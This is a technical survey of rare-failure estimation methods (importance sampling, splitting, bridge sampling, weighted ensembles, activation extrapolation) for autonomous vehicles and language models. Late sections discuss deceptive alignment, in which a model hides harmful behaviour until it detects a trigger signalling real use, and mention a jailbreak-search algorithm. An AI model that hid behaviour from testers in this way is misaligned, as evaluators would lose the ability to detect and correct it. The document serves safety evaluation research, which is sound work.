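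It's also unclear how these events relate to crashes. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the center of the tested car and ended the simulation when the bodies touched, so a crash doesn't bring the score to zero. In their example videos, one crash scored 0.56 seconds, while a test without a crash scored 0.23. Sideswipes get lower scores than front or rear collisions because the other car is closer to the center, so a strict threshold selects mostly sideswipes. The estimated probability is the rate of low scores, which can differ greatly from the crash rate.

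### Proposals that react to events

So far, the proposal has set the conditions at the start of a test. But many crashes depend on what happens during the test, such as another driver braking just as the tested car changes lanes. To skew these events efficiently, the proposal has to account for the current situation.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, extended the cross-entropy method by training a neural network that takes the current state of the simulation and gives a probability for each possible disturbance at the next step. As in the original method, they keep the most dangerous simulations and refit the network to them, giving each simulation a weight. The mathematics is close to that of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error.

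The weight of a whole simulation is the product, over all its steps, of

(normal probability of the disturbance) / (proposal's probability of the disturbance)

The probabilities of everything else that happens cancel, so the tester doesn't need a formula for the simulator or for the tested system.

One test of the method used a controller that balances a pendulum upright for 20 steps while random pushes disturb it. When the pushes come in a few fixed sizes, the controller fails about 2.5 times in 100,000. With 50,000 simulations, the average error was about 99% of the true rate for naive Monte Carlo, about 51% for a cross-entropy proposal that ignored the pendulum's state, and 11% for the best version of the new method. The true errors could be slightly different, because the reference rate was estimated from 5 million random simulations with only about 125 failures and has a relative error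 of about 9%. A pendulum is far simpler than traffic, and in early trials the method failed when there were many disturbances to control at once.

### Several kinds of crash

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. When Corso and colleagues used pushes of any size and a single bell-curve proposal, the proposal usually learned to produce falls in only one direction, and the estimates averaged about half the true rate. The errors were consistent, at 51% plus or minus 2%, so repeating the experiment would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

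The same thing can happen in the one-dimensional example. Suppose the car crashes when x is above 4 or below −4, perhaps because very hesitant drivers confuse it as much as very aggressive ones. If the tester starts from normal traffic and refits only the mean, the values of x in the dangerous tests average to 0, so the proposal stays centered on the safest point. If the tester starts from a mean of 3, the mean settles at 4.23 and the proposal almost never samples x below −4. With 450 tests, this second proposal gives an estimate of half the true rate, although the error estimated from the spread of the results is 10%.

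Refitting the standard deviation as well solves the problem here. The proposal becomes a wide bell curve centered on 0 that covers both sides, and reaching a 10% relative error takes about 1,750 tests. A mixture of two narrow curves, one centered on each kind of crash, needs 450. With real traffic, the tester may not know how many kinds of crash there are, and a curve wide enough to cover them all would waste most of the tests on conditions that are neither dangerous nor realistic.

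Corso and colleagues used a mixture of proposals without specifying the kinds of failure in advance. After each round, they assigned every simulation to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then refitted each proposal only to its own simulations. With two proposals, one ended up pushing the pendulum left and the other right, and the average error fell from 51% to 10%. Adding the distribution of normal conditions to make the mixture defensive didn't help, probably because draws from it almost never contain failures this rare.

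### Traffic with many dimensions

Skewing a quantity that has no effect on crashes still increases the spread of the weights. If the quantity follows a bell curve and the proposal shifts its mean by d standard deviations, the average squared weight among failures grows by a factor of exp(d²), and the number of tests needed grows by roughly the same factor. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in one such quantity adds about 1% to the number of tests. The same shift in each of 404 such quantities, if they are independent, multiplies it by exp(4.04), or about 57.

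Such shifts arise by accident when the tester refits the proposal to a few tests. With 50 kept tests of equal weight, the error in each fitted mean is about 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations. Over 404 irrelevant quantities, these errors would multiply the number of tests needed by exp(404/50), or about 3,200. O'Kelly and colleagues kept 50 tests per round in their main search, but avoided this problem by letting each network weight's mean move by at most 0.01. This kept the importance weights manageable, but it also limited how dangerous the proposal could make the other drivers.

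Another solution is either to avoid fitting a proposal, as splitting and bridge sampling do by moving simulations through a series of intermediate thresholds, or to settle for a certified upper bound on the failure rate. A third is to skew very few variables.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues took this last approach in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). In their simulations, the surrounding cars almost always drive as people did in the recordings. At a critical moment, the program picks the car that poses the greatest danger and a dangerous maneuver for it, such as cutting in. A neural network then sets the probability of that maneuver. All other moments and cars cancel out of the weight.

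Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic is relevant to a crash. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted the non-critical moments from the training data and joined the rest, which is why they call the method dense. In their basic test, 400 meters of driving on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. The reward penalizes crashes with large weights, so the network learns to reduce the variance of the estimate instead of causing as many crashes as possible.

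They also had to generate the network's training data with a separate, fixed policy. When the network generated its own, it caused more and more crashes while the estimated crash rate fell below the true one. This probably happened because a network trained this way gets no penalty for a kind of crash it has stopped producing, however common that crash is in normal traffic.

The table shows how many tests are needed for a 90% confidence interval with a half-width of 30%, which corresponds to a relative error of about 18%.

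| Test | Normal traffic | Skewed traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-meter highway, crashes were about 20,000 times more common in the skewed traffic than in normal traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold because of dispersion in the weights. By the formula that separates event scarcity from weight dispersion, dispersion accounts for about 90% of the remaining variance. The reduction is still much larger than O'Kelly and colleagues achieved, and the same traffic worked about as well for a second driving model without retraining.

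Feng and colleagues checked this result against 234 million simulations of normal traffic and found that the two crash rates agreed. At a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, those simulations contained only about 37 crashes. That is enough to confirm the overall crash rate to within about 16%, but too few to test well whether the method gets each type of crash right.

The figures for the real car need more caution, because the gain is about 70 times larger than in any of the simulations and is based on the least data. The car drove on real test tracks among virtual cars, and nobody drove it through 25 million ordinary tests for comparison. The width of the confidence interval was itself estimated from only 156 tests, and it can't reflect a type of crash that didn't occur in them.

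### The gap between the simulator and the road

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that skewed traffic gives the same average result as simulated normal traffic. Importance sampling can't show whether simulated normal traffic has the same crash rate as a real road.

One source of error is the distribution fitted to the recordings. Zhao and colleagues found that an exponential and a Pareto distribution fitted the recorded times to collision almost equally well, and they chose the exponential because it was simpler. But the two can differ greatly in the tail, where the crashes are. Suppose both have a mean of 1. An exponential distribution gives a value above 10 with probability 4.5 in 100,000, while a Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 0.1 gives 57 in 100,000, so choosing the wrong one could make the estimated crash rate wrong by a factor of 12.

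The recordings may also come from the wrong kind of traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues note that data on human drivers doesn't show how people behave around automated cars. Drivers who learn that an automated car always brakes might cut in front of it more often. Feng and colleagues varied only the other vehicles and the shape of the road, so their estimate leaves out any crashes caused by weather, roadworks or faulty traffic signals. The tested car can also differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues warn that their emergency brake is an approximation and may not represent the brake in production cars well.

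O'Kelly and colleagues argue that skewed simulation can still find dangerous situations when the traffic model is inaccurate, but estimating the crash rate requires accurate probabilities. Testers can check some of those probabilities on the road. Fatal crashes are too rare to count, but hard braking, near misses and minor collisions are common enough. Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers could detect even an injury rate as low as that of human drivers within a few million miles. If the simulator predicts these events badly, there is little reason to trust its estimate of the death rate. Accurate predictions make that estimate more credible, although deaths may have causes that minor incidents don't share. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain whatever methods testers developed, and recommended regulations that can change as evidence from the road builds up.

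## Very rare failures: advancing through intermediate thresholds

The cross-entropy method raises its threshold in stages for only one purpose, which is to find a proposal, and it may not find a good one when there are hundreds of conditions to fit. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951, doesn't need a proposal because it computes the estimate directly from the stages.

Suppose each test has a danger score s that rises as the test gets closer to failing, and the test fails if s reaches L_K. The tester places lower thresholds L_1, L_2 and so on below L_K. A test that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

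mu = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

Even if mu is tiny, each factor can be large enough to measure with a moderate number of tests. The difficulty is in drawing tests that have already passed a threshold. Adaptive multilevel splitting does this by copying the tests that got there and varying the copies:

1. Draw N tests from the target distribution and score them.
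2. Set the next threshold at the score that a chosen share of the tests reach, such as the top 10%. If that is beyond the failure threshold, use the failure threshold instead.
3. Record the share of tests that reach the threshold, and discard the rest. If this was the failure threshold, go to step 6.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N tests again.
5. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it below the threshold. Then return to step 2.
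6. Multiply the recorded shares.

The usual rule for step 5 is Metropolis–Hastings sampling. Suppose a proposed change keeps the copy above the threshold, and the reverse change would be equally likely to be proposed. The tester then accepts the change with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if the ratio is above 1, where p is the probability of the conditions in normal use. After enough changes, the copies are distributed like fresh draws from the part of the target distribution above the threshold.

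In the bell-curve example, where the car crashes when x is above 4, the thresholds would be about 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, each passed by a tenth of the tests that passed the one before. About 31.7% of the tests above 3.72 are also above 4, so the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.317, or 3.17 in 100,000. Because every share except the last is 10% by design, the estimate depends only on the number of rounds and the last share.

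### One in a billion in nine levels

If mu is one in a billion, it can be split into nine levels, each with a one in ten chance of advancing. With 10,000 independent tests at a level, the squared relative error of the measured share that advances is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.0009, a relative error of 3%. Squared relative errors approximately add up when we multiply independent estimates, so nine levels give 0.0081, a relative error of 9%, from 90,000 runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 123 billion runs for the same error.

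The spacing of the thresholds matters little unless they are far apart. With 90,000 runs in total, thirty levels that are each passed with probability one half give a relative error of 10%, while three levels that are each passed with probability one in 1,000 give 32%.

This calculation assumes that the tests at each level are independent, but the copies start out identical. If they never changed, the whole population would be copies of the best of the first 10,000 tests after four levels, and no later test could score higher. The small changes in step 5 make the copies more independent, but each change needs a new run to find its score. With 20 changes per copy at each of the last eight levels, the total rises from 90,000 runs to about 1.6 million. That is still about 77,000 times fewer than naive Monte Carlo needs.

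The score also has to rise gradually on the way to a failure. Suppose the tested car has one kind of crash that develops gradually and happens once in a billion tests, and a sensor fault that causes a sudden crash once in a million. The score doesn't rise before the fault occurs, and no series of small changes to a near miss leads to it. With 10,000 tests in the first population, there is a 99% chance that none has the fault. Splitting then estimates a crash rate of about one in a billion, which is 1,000 times too low. In the other 1%, copies of the one faulty test fill the population and the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. For sudden failures like this, splitting is no better than naive Monte Carlo with the first 10,000 tests.

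### Image classifiers and aircraft

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) used splitting to estimate how often small changes to an input make a neural network fail. For an image classifier, the target distribution can be all changes to one picture up to a certain size, each equally likely. The danger score is the network's highest output for any other class minus its output for the original class, so the network changes its answer when the score reaches zero.

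Webb and colleagues also consider a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another one by choosing among five actions, such as a hard left turn. Formal verification can prove that such a network never breaks a given safety rule, but it doesn't scale to the network sizes used in many applications. If it finds a violation, it doesn't show how common violations are. Webb and colleagues report that splitting could reproduce the results of formal verification on benchmark problems and also worked on larger networks.

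They chose splitting over the cross-entropy method because importance sampling works poorly with many inputs, such as the 404 network weights in O'Kelly and colleagues' highway simulations. Splitting doesn't require fitting a proposal distribution, and its small changes to the inputs preserve the normal-use distribution of quantities that don't affect failures.

Ordinary splitting would run forever on a network that never fails, because the thresholds would keep rising without reaching failure. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a rate of zero. A reported zero guarantees only that the *estimate* would have been below the minimum. It doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate, as 3/n does after a clean run, because splitting may have missed a whole region of failures.

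### Bridge sampling

A hard threshold gives the search no direction. A small change is either allowed or rejected, and the tester can't tell which changes would bring a test closer to failure. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty on safe tests. If d(x) is how far a test falls short of failing, and zero for failures, they draw tests in proportion to

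p(x) × exp(−β × d(x))

At β = 0 this is the target distribution. As β grows, safe tests become less likely while failures keep their original weight. The sampler can follow the slope of the danger score towards failure if the tester can calculate that slope from the simulator or a surrogate.

In the bell-curve example, let d(x) be 4 − x for tests that pass. At β = 4, a test at x = 3 keeps only 1.8% of its original weight. The total weight of all tests falls from 1 to 0.000199, and 15.9% of the tests drawn are crashes. Multiplying the total weight by the fraction of crashes gives the failure rate, 3.17 in 100,000.

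In practice, the tester has to estimate how much the total weight falls. Sinha and colleagues raise β in steps and use bridge sampling to estimate the ratio of the totals before and after each step:

new total / old total = average of √(new weight / old weight) over tests from the old distribution, divided by the average of √(old weight / new weight) over tests from the new one

The estimate uses tests from both sides of the step and is accurate if the two distributions overlap well. Smaller steps would improve the overlap but take more simulations. Sinha and colleagues instead train a neural network to transform each distribution into roughly a standard bell curve. An invertible transformation doesn't change the totals, so it can increase the overlap without changing the answer.

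They tested the method on a control system that had passed formal verification but now faced different conditions, on rocket designs, and on two learned systems for autonomous navigation. They report that it outperformed competing methods. Like splitting, the method depends on a score that gives some warning of failure, and following the slope doesn't help with a fault that appears suddenly.

### Splitting on a language model's activations

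Splitting is hard to apply to text because words can't be changed by very small amounts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. The method uses the 512 activations just before the model's final step, which turns them into a score for each possible next token. A failure occurs when a chosen token gets the highest score, and the danger score is that token's score minus the highest score among the others.

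Step 5 requires the probability of each set of activations in normal use, which nobody can calculate exactly. Parulekar and Liu approximate it with a formula called the fitted prior. They run the model on 65,536 prompts from the target distribution and rescale the activations to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. They treat each rescaled activation as an independent draw from a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve.

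The method therefore estimates the failure rate under the fitted prior, and any difference between the prior and the real activations introduces bias that more splitting tests can't remove. Uncorrelated activations can still depend on each other, for example by taking extreme values together, and the prior may allow activations that no prompt produces.

The tails of the prior matter most. Parulekar and Liu tried several priors on 12 tokens, with random hexadecimal characters as prompts. With a normal curve, the estimates for 11 of the 12 tokens were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with one for the Student-t curve they chose. A curve with even heavier tails produced no errors this large, and neither did a version of their chosen curve that lets activations take extreme values together. On two other prompt distributions, the choice of prior made much less difference.

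Repeating the estimate doesn't reveal this bias. They ran the method five times on each of 264 tokens, including 24 chosen because earlier estimates had been far too low. Estimates for the same token typically varied by no more than a factor of about 1.3, but the errors varied between tokens by factors of roughly 5 to 1,000, depending on the model and prompts. Insufficient change in the copies probably wasn't the cause. In the runs they examined, a copy's score became nearly independent of its earlier value after about 10 changes, and each copy went through 900 changes per level.

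They compared splitting with the methods from Wu and Hilton's study, using the same kinds of prompts and models with one, two and four layers. The two importance-sampling methods, which search for prompts that produce the token, often found none for the rarest tokens and so estimated a probability of zero. The best of the methods from that study was quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent. It tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

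Splitting was less biased but more erratic across tokens. The table shows average losses under two versions of Parulekar and Liu's loss function, where lower is better within each version.

| Model | Errors in both directions count about equally: splitting | Same: logit decomposition | Underestimates count much more: splitting | Same: logit decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
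| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting also did better mainly on the rarest tokens. For tokens more common than about 5 in 10 million, logit decomposition did better on the two larger models even when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. A tester who most wants to avoid underestimating a risk would therefore do better with logit decomposition on these models.

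Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as logit decomposition, and 3 to 7 times as long as the importance-sampling methods. Parulekar and Liu keep the top 60% at each level, so reaching one in a billion takes about 40 levels. With 2,000 copies and 900 changes per copy at each level, that requires more than 70 million evaluations. Each evaluation involves only the last step of a small model. Using full runs of a large model instead would take far too much compute.

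### Copying and merging partial texts

When a model writes its answer partly at random, the tester can split without making small changes at all. Two copies of the same half-finished answer will usually diverge as the model continues them. Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from simulations of molecules, uses this fact to estimate the probability of a rare answer to a fixed prompt:

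1. Start N empty answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the original model extend every answer by a few tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the partial answers into groups that seem similarly likely to end in the rare event.
4. Give each group roughly the same number of places. Fill a group's places by drawing from its members, with repeats allowed, in proportion to their weights. Divide the group's total weight equally among its places.
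5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are almost complete, then extend them to the end and add up the weights of those that count as failures.

Suppose 98 of 100 partial answers look harmless and two look dangerous. The model generates 50 continuations for each group. Each continuation of a harmless-looking answer has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each continuation of a dangerous-looking one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. The test then includes 50 continuations of dangerous-looking answers instead of two, and each failure among them adds only 0.0004 to the estimate.

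To see why the estimate is unbiased, give each partial answer a value equal to its true chance of ending in failure. At the start, the weighted total of these values is mu. When the original model extends an answer, its value may rise or fall, but on average it stays the same. For a group with total weight W and n places, the average total after copying is

n × (W/n) × Σ (weight / W) × value = Σ weight × value

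which is what it was before copying. Both W and n cancel, so the weighted total still averages mu at the end, when every value is 0 or 1. This holds for any grouping, even a random one, as long as every occupied group gets at least one place and the tester groups the answers using only what the model has written so far. Bad groups increase the variance, because answers with very different chances of failure then replace one another.

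Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, and used a classifier to score each story's toxicity. About 1.2 in 100,000 continuations of one opening were toxic. When they grouped partial stories by toxicity score, the estimates were less precise than with naive Monte Carlo, because the start of a story is a poor predictor of later toxicity. Grouping early text by the model's activations and switching to the toxicity score later worked better.

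The table compares methods at 14,336 samples per estimate and gives estimates per 100,000 stories. The naive figures and the relative efficiencies of the two proposal-based methods are calculated from the reported standard deviations and the reference rate. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo learns to steer the text towards the rare event as the model generates it.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Efficiency relative to naive |
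|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.16 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 0.63 |

With the toxicity score alone, 97% of the final stories were toxic, yet the estimate was worse than with the activations, where 77% were.

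The gain of about two is small, and a single estimate still has a relative error of about 160%. The gain also depends on which activations the tester uses. Another choice gave an efficiency of 1.01, and the tester would not know in advance which choice was better. We can't tell from the average estimates which method is most accurate, because the reference rate comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million and has a relative error of 28%.

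In three categories of harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble sampling came closer to the reference rates than both proposal-based methods. Its average errors were 14%, 16% and 26%. But in two of those categories the rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough for naive Monte Carlo to be at least about as precise with the same 1,024 samples. The third category, where the rate was 0.25%, is more encouraging because the weighted ensemble's standard deviation was less than half that of naive Monte Carlo, though this result comes from only five repetitions.

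The method's clearest advantage appeared when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of failure after sampling. For another story opening, they lowered the toxicity threshold so that about seven times as many stories counted as failures, then estimated the new failure rate from the old samples. The two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low because their proposals had concentrated on the original failures. Weighted ensemble estimates that used activations were within about 2% of the reference rate.

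### Choosing between splitting and importance sampling

If the tester can find a good proposal, importance sampling usually needs fewer runs than splitting. In the bell-curve example, splitting needs about 19,000 runs for a 10% relative error, even if making the copies independent takes no extra runs. The cross-entropy method needs about 3,450, including the search for a proposal.

Splitting is more useful when the tester can't find a good proposal or easily calculate its probabilities, because it doesn't need the ratio p/q. Splitting with small changes still compares the target probabilities of the old and new conditions, while weighted ensemble sampling only requires that the tester can pause the model, copy its partial answers and continue them. With a commercial model, the tester may be able to do this without access to the activations, but would then have to group answers by their text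 alone.

Splitting can also lose a kind of failure by chance. Suppose one kind of crash accounts for 1% of the tests above the first threshold but half of all crashes. If 100 tests survive that threshold, there is a 37% chance that none is of this kind. If none is, and small changes to the surviving tests can't produce one, the final estimate will be about half the true rate. A larger population makes this less likely. In weighted ensemble sampling, it also helps to put each known kind in its own group, because every occupied group keeps at least one test.

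The tester can also use splitting to find failures and then fit a proposal to them. Sinha and colleagues note that the networks they train for bridge sampling can serve as proposals. Fresh tests drawn from such a proposal give an ordinary importance-sampling estimate, but the tester should add draws from normal use in case splitting missed a kind of failure.

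## Language models: rare outputs across a distribution of prompts

Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with methods that Wu and Hilton developed in 2024 for the same task. The tester draws a random prompt x of k independent tokens, so p(x) = p_1(x_1) × … × p_k(x_k), and the model always outputs the token with the highest score. The failure rate is the probability that this token is a chosen target, t.

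Wu and Hilton used three transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. For each model and each of eight prompt distributions, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. On prompts of random hexadecimal characters, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens. In total, there were about 5,900 rates to estimate. With 65,536 model calls per estimate, even a target with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would appear only 0.66 times on average under naive Monte Carlo.

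### Searching for prompts that produce the token

Wu and Hilton's first method, independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS), keeps the tokens independent and changes only their probabilities at each position:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) × exp( s_i(x_i) / T )

Here s_i(x_i) estimates how much token x_i at position i raises the score of t. It is computed from the gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in the input, averaged over prompts drawn from q. Because q and s_i depend on each other, the tester has to update them in turn. The temperature, T, sets how strongly q is skewed.

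Suppose a position holds one of 16 characters with equal probability, and that s_i is 2 for the letter f and 0 for the rest. With T = 1, the probability of f rises from 6% to 33%, so f has a weight of 0.19 and every other character has a weight of 1.4. With T = 0.5, the probability of f rises to 78%. The weight of a whole prompt is the product of the weights at all its positions. The tester can calculate it exactly, because normalizing the new probabilities at each position requires only a sum over the vocabulary.

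ITGIS works well when each token contributes separately to the score of t. But suppose the model outputs t only when the last two characters match. A proposal that samples each position independently can't favor matching pairs in general. If it gives f a probability of 90% in both positions, it produces "ff" most of the time, but each of the other 15 matching pairs comes up only once in 22,500 tests and has a weight of 88. This under-coverage will usually make the estimate far too low.

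The second method, Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS), scores the prompt as a whole:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp( M_t(x) / T )

where M_t(x) is the model's score for t. This proposal can favor every matching pair at once, but nobody can draw from it directly, because making it add up to 1 would take a sum over all possible prompts. Wu and Hilton instead walk through the prompts with Metropolis–Hastings sampling, the same rule that splitting uses to vary its copies:

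1. Start from some prompt x.
2. Pick a position at random and use the gradient to estimate how each possible replacement token would change the score of t.
3. Draw a replacement, with higher probabilities for tokens that the gradient favors. Call the new prompt x′.
4. Move to x′ with probability min(1, q(x′) × φ(x | x′) / (q(x) × φ(x′ | x))), where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. Otherwise stay at x.
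5. Return to step 2, and keep the prompts visited along the way as the sample.

Steps 2 and 3 adapt greedy coordinate gradient, an algorithm that attackers use to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. The φ terms correct for the bias that the gradient introduces, so in the long run the walk visits each prompt x with probability q(x).

The unknown total cancels in step 4, but it comes back in the weight:

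p(x)/q(x) = Z × exp( −M_t(x) / T )

Z is the average of exp(M_t(x)/T) over the target distribution. The tester can estimate it from random prompts, or cancel it by dividing by the sum of the weights (self-normalisation). Either way, T has to be a compromise. If T is too small, a few rare prompts with very high scores dominate Z, and estimating Z becomes a rare-event problem too. If T is too large, the walk rarely reaches prompts that produce t. Consecutive prompts differ by at most one token, so 1,000 steps give much less information than 1,000 independent draws.

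*Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (Cao, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version of MHIS with delayed acceptance. Delayed acceptance generally uses a fast approximation to reject most bad moves before the slow calculation, then corrects for the approximation's errors with a second acceptance step. The walk still has to find prompts that produce t.

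### Estimating without a failing prompt

Wu and Hilton call their other two methods activation extrapolation. These methods run the model on prompts drawn at random from p(x), fit a distribution to its activations, and calculate how often activations from that distribution would produce t. They don't require a prompt that produces t or the value of p(x) for any prompt.

Quadratic logit decomposition takes the activations just before the model's final step and rescales them to be uncorrelated with equal variance. It then splits each set of activations into part a, which lies along one chosen direction, and part b, which is the rest. Wu and Hilton choose the direction of the shortest vector of rescaled activations that makes the model output t. If the rescaled activations followed a bell curve, that vector would be the most likely of all those that produce t.

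The method then treats a and b as independent and combines the a from each prompt with the b from every prompt. This turns n real prompts into n² artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of these that produce t. With 65,536 prompts there are about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the random prompts Wu and Hilton drew for their reference values. Sorting the a parts lets the computer quickly count the combinations that produce t for each b, without checking every one.

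Suppose the model outputs t only when both parts, a and b, are unusually high, and each is high on 1 prompt in 1,000. If they are independent, t comes out once in a million prompts. A sample of 65,536 prompts will contain about 66 with a high a and 66 with a high b, but probably none with both. Pairing every a with every b gives about 4,300 pairs where both are high out of 4.3 billion, or 1 in a million, with a relative error of about 17%.

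This estimate depends entirely on the assumption that a and b are independent. If a high value of a makes a high value of b ten times more likely, the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the estimate is ten times too low. If the two high values never occur together, the model never outputs t, but the estimate is still 1 in a million. As with the fitted prior in splitting, rescaling the activations doesn't rule out either case. The method also helps only when both parts affect whether the model outputs t. If the model output t whenever a alone passed a level that it reaches once in a million prompts, the sample would probably contain no such a, and combining the sampled a parts with different b parts wouldn't produce one.

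The fourth method, Gaussian logit difference, is a simple baseline. On each prompt, the tester records the target token's score minus the highest score, then fits a bell curve to these differences and calculates how much of the curve lies above zero. If the mean is −12 and the standard deviation is 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean and the estimate is 1 in a billion. A standard deviation of 2.2 would make the estimate 25 times higher, so a curve that fits most of the data well can still give a very inaccurate estimate of the tail.

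### Which methods did best

In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance-sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't represent. Results also varied considerably between prompt distributions.

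This ranking depends on how they scored the methods. They first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which replaces estimates of zero with more reasonable values. In practice, a tester doesn't know the true rates and can't make this adjustment. Without it, quadratic logit decomposition beat both searches in Parulekar and Liu's comparison. Search was better at distinguishing more likely tokens from less likely ones, but a raw estimate of zero from a failed search is no more informative than one from naive Monte Carlo.

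All of these results come from an artificial task. Tokens in real prompts aren't independent, and ITGIS is defined only for independent tokens. MHIS could in principle use prompts from a generative model, but drawing replacement tokens would be harder. The two extrapolation methods would work unchanged.

The failures are artificial too, since developers could simply block a single dangerous token. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, says that the failures people worry about probably involve long outputs or a series of actions. It suggests using a second model to turn these into yes-or-no events. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. MHIS and both extrapolation methods use the score of t to tell how close a prompt came to failing,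 but a judge's yes or no at the end of a long answer doesn't directly provide such a score.

### The case against searching

The Center prefers activation extrapolation even though it did worse in the first comparison. The Center didn't try stronger sampling methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, and acknowledges that they might have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS.

Its main argument is that some failures are too hard to find. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits with no apparent pattern. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular output, but treating the bits as random gives an easy estimate of how often that output occurs, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. In a less extreme case, the first 30 bits are all zero for about one input in a billion. A search that does no better than guessing has a 0.006% chance of finding such an input in 65,536 tries,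 but the one-in-a-billion estimate can be calculated without trying any inputs.

The practical concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing but causes harm when it detects some sign of real use. A search may never find that sign. The Center suggests using a prompt distribution wide enough to give every possible real prompt some probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic.

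In ordinary adversarial training, developers find prompts that make the model fail and train it on them. With a method that estimates the failure rate without searching for such prompts, they could instead train the model to lower the estimate, even if they never found a failure. However, this training could exploit errors in the estimate and lower it without making the model safer.

The hash example shows that estimating can be easier than searching, but not that quadratic logit decomposition would catch a deceptive model. Suppose a cue appears in one prompt in a billion, and the model detects it with a component that is otherwise inactive. A sample of 65,536 prompts has a 0.007% chance of including the cue. Without the cue, the component is inactive throughout the sample, and recombining the sampled activations can't reproduce its active state. The hash calculation works because treating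 the output as random is correct, but for a model with a hidden trigger, that assumption fails on the prompts that contain the trigger.

The wider the prompt distribution, the less probability each prompt gets. If the cue has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the tester has to distinguish that from zero, but an attacker who knows the cue can still use it every time. None of Wu and Hilton's targets had a deliberately hidden trigger, so their experiment doesn't test the Center's argument directly. It does show that search can work on small models when nobody has tried to hide the target.

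### Calculating the rate from the model's weights

An estimator would have to use the network's weights (the numbers learned in training, not importance weights) to find a component that no sampled prompt activates. In 2025 the Center redirected its research towards estimators of this kind. *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as an algorithm that takes an explanation of a network's structure and calculates the network's expected output from it. The explanation could be as large as the network, and people wouldn't need to understand it. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the underlying conjecture that an algorithm using a network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

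The Center has achieved this for one simple kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers multilayer perceptrons (networks that pass their input through a series of fully connected layers) with random, untrained weights. The algorithm starts with a bell-curve distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer changes it. It tracks the means and variances of the activations and their largest departures from a bell curve, without running the network on any actual input.

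To reach an error of ε on a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers hadn't optimized it for the hardware.

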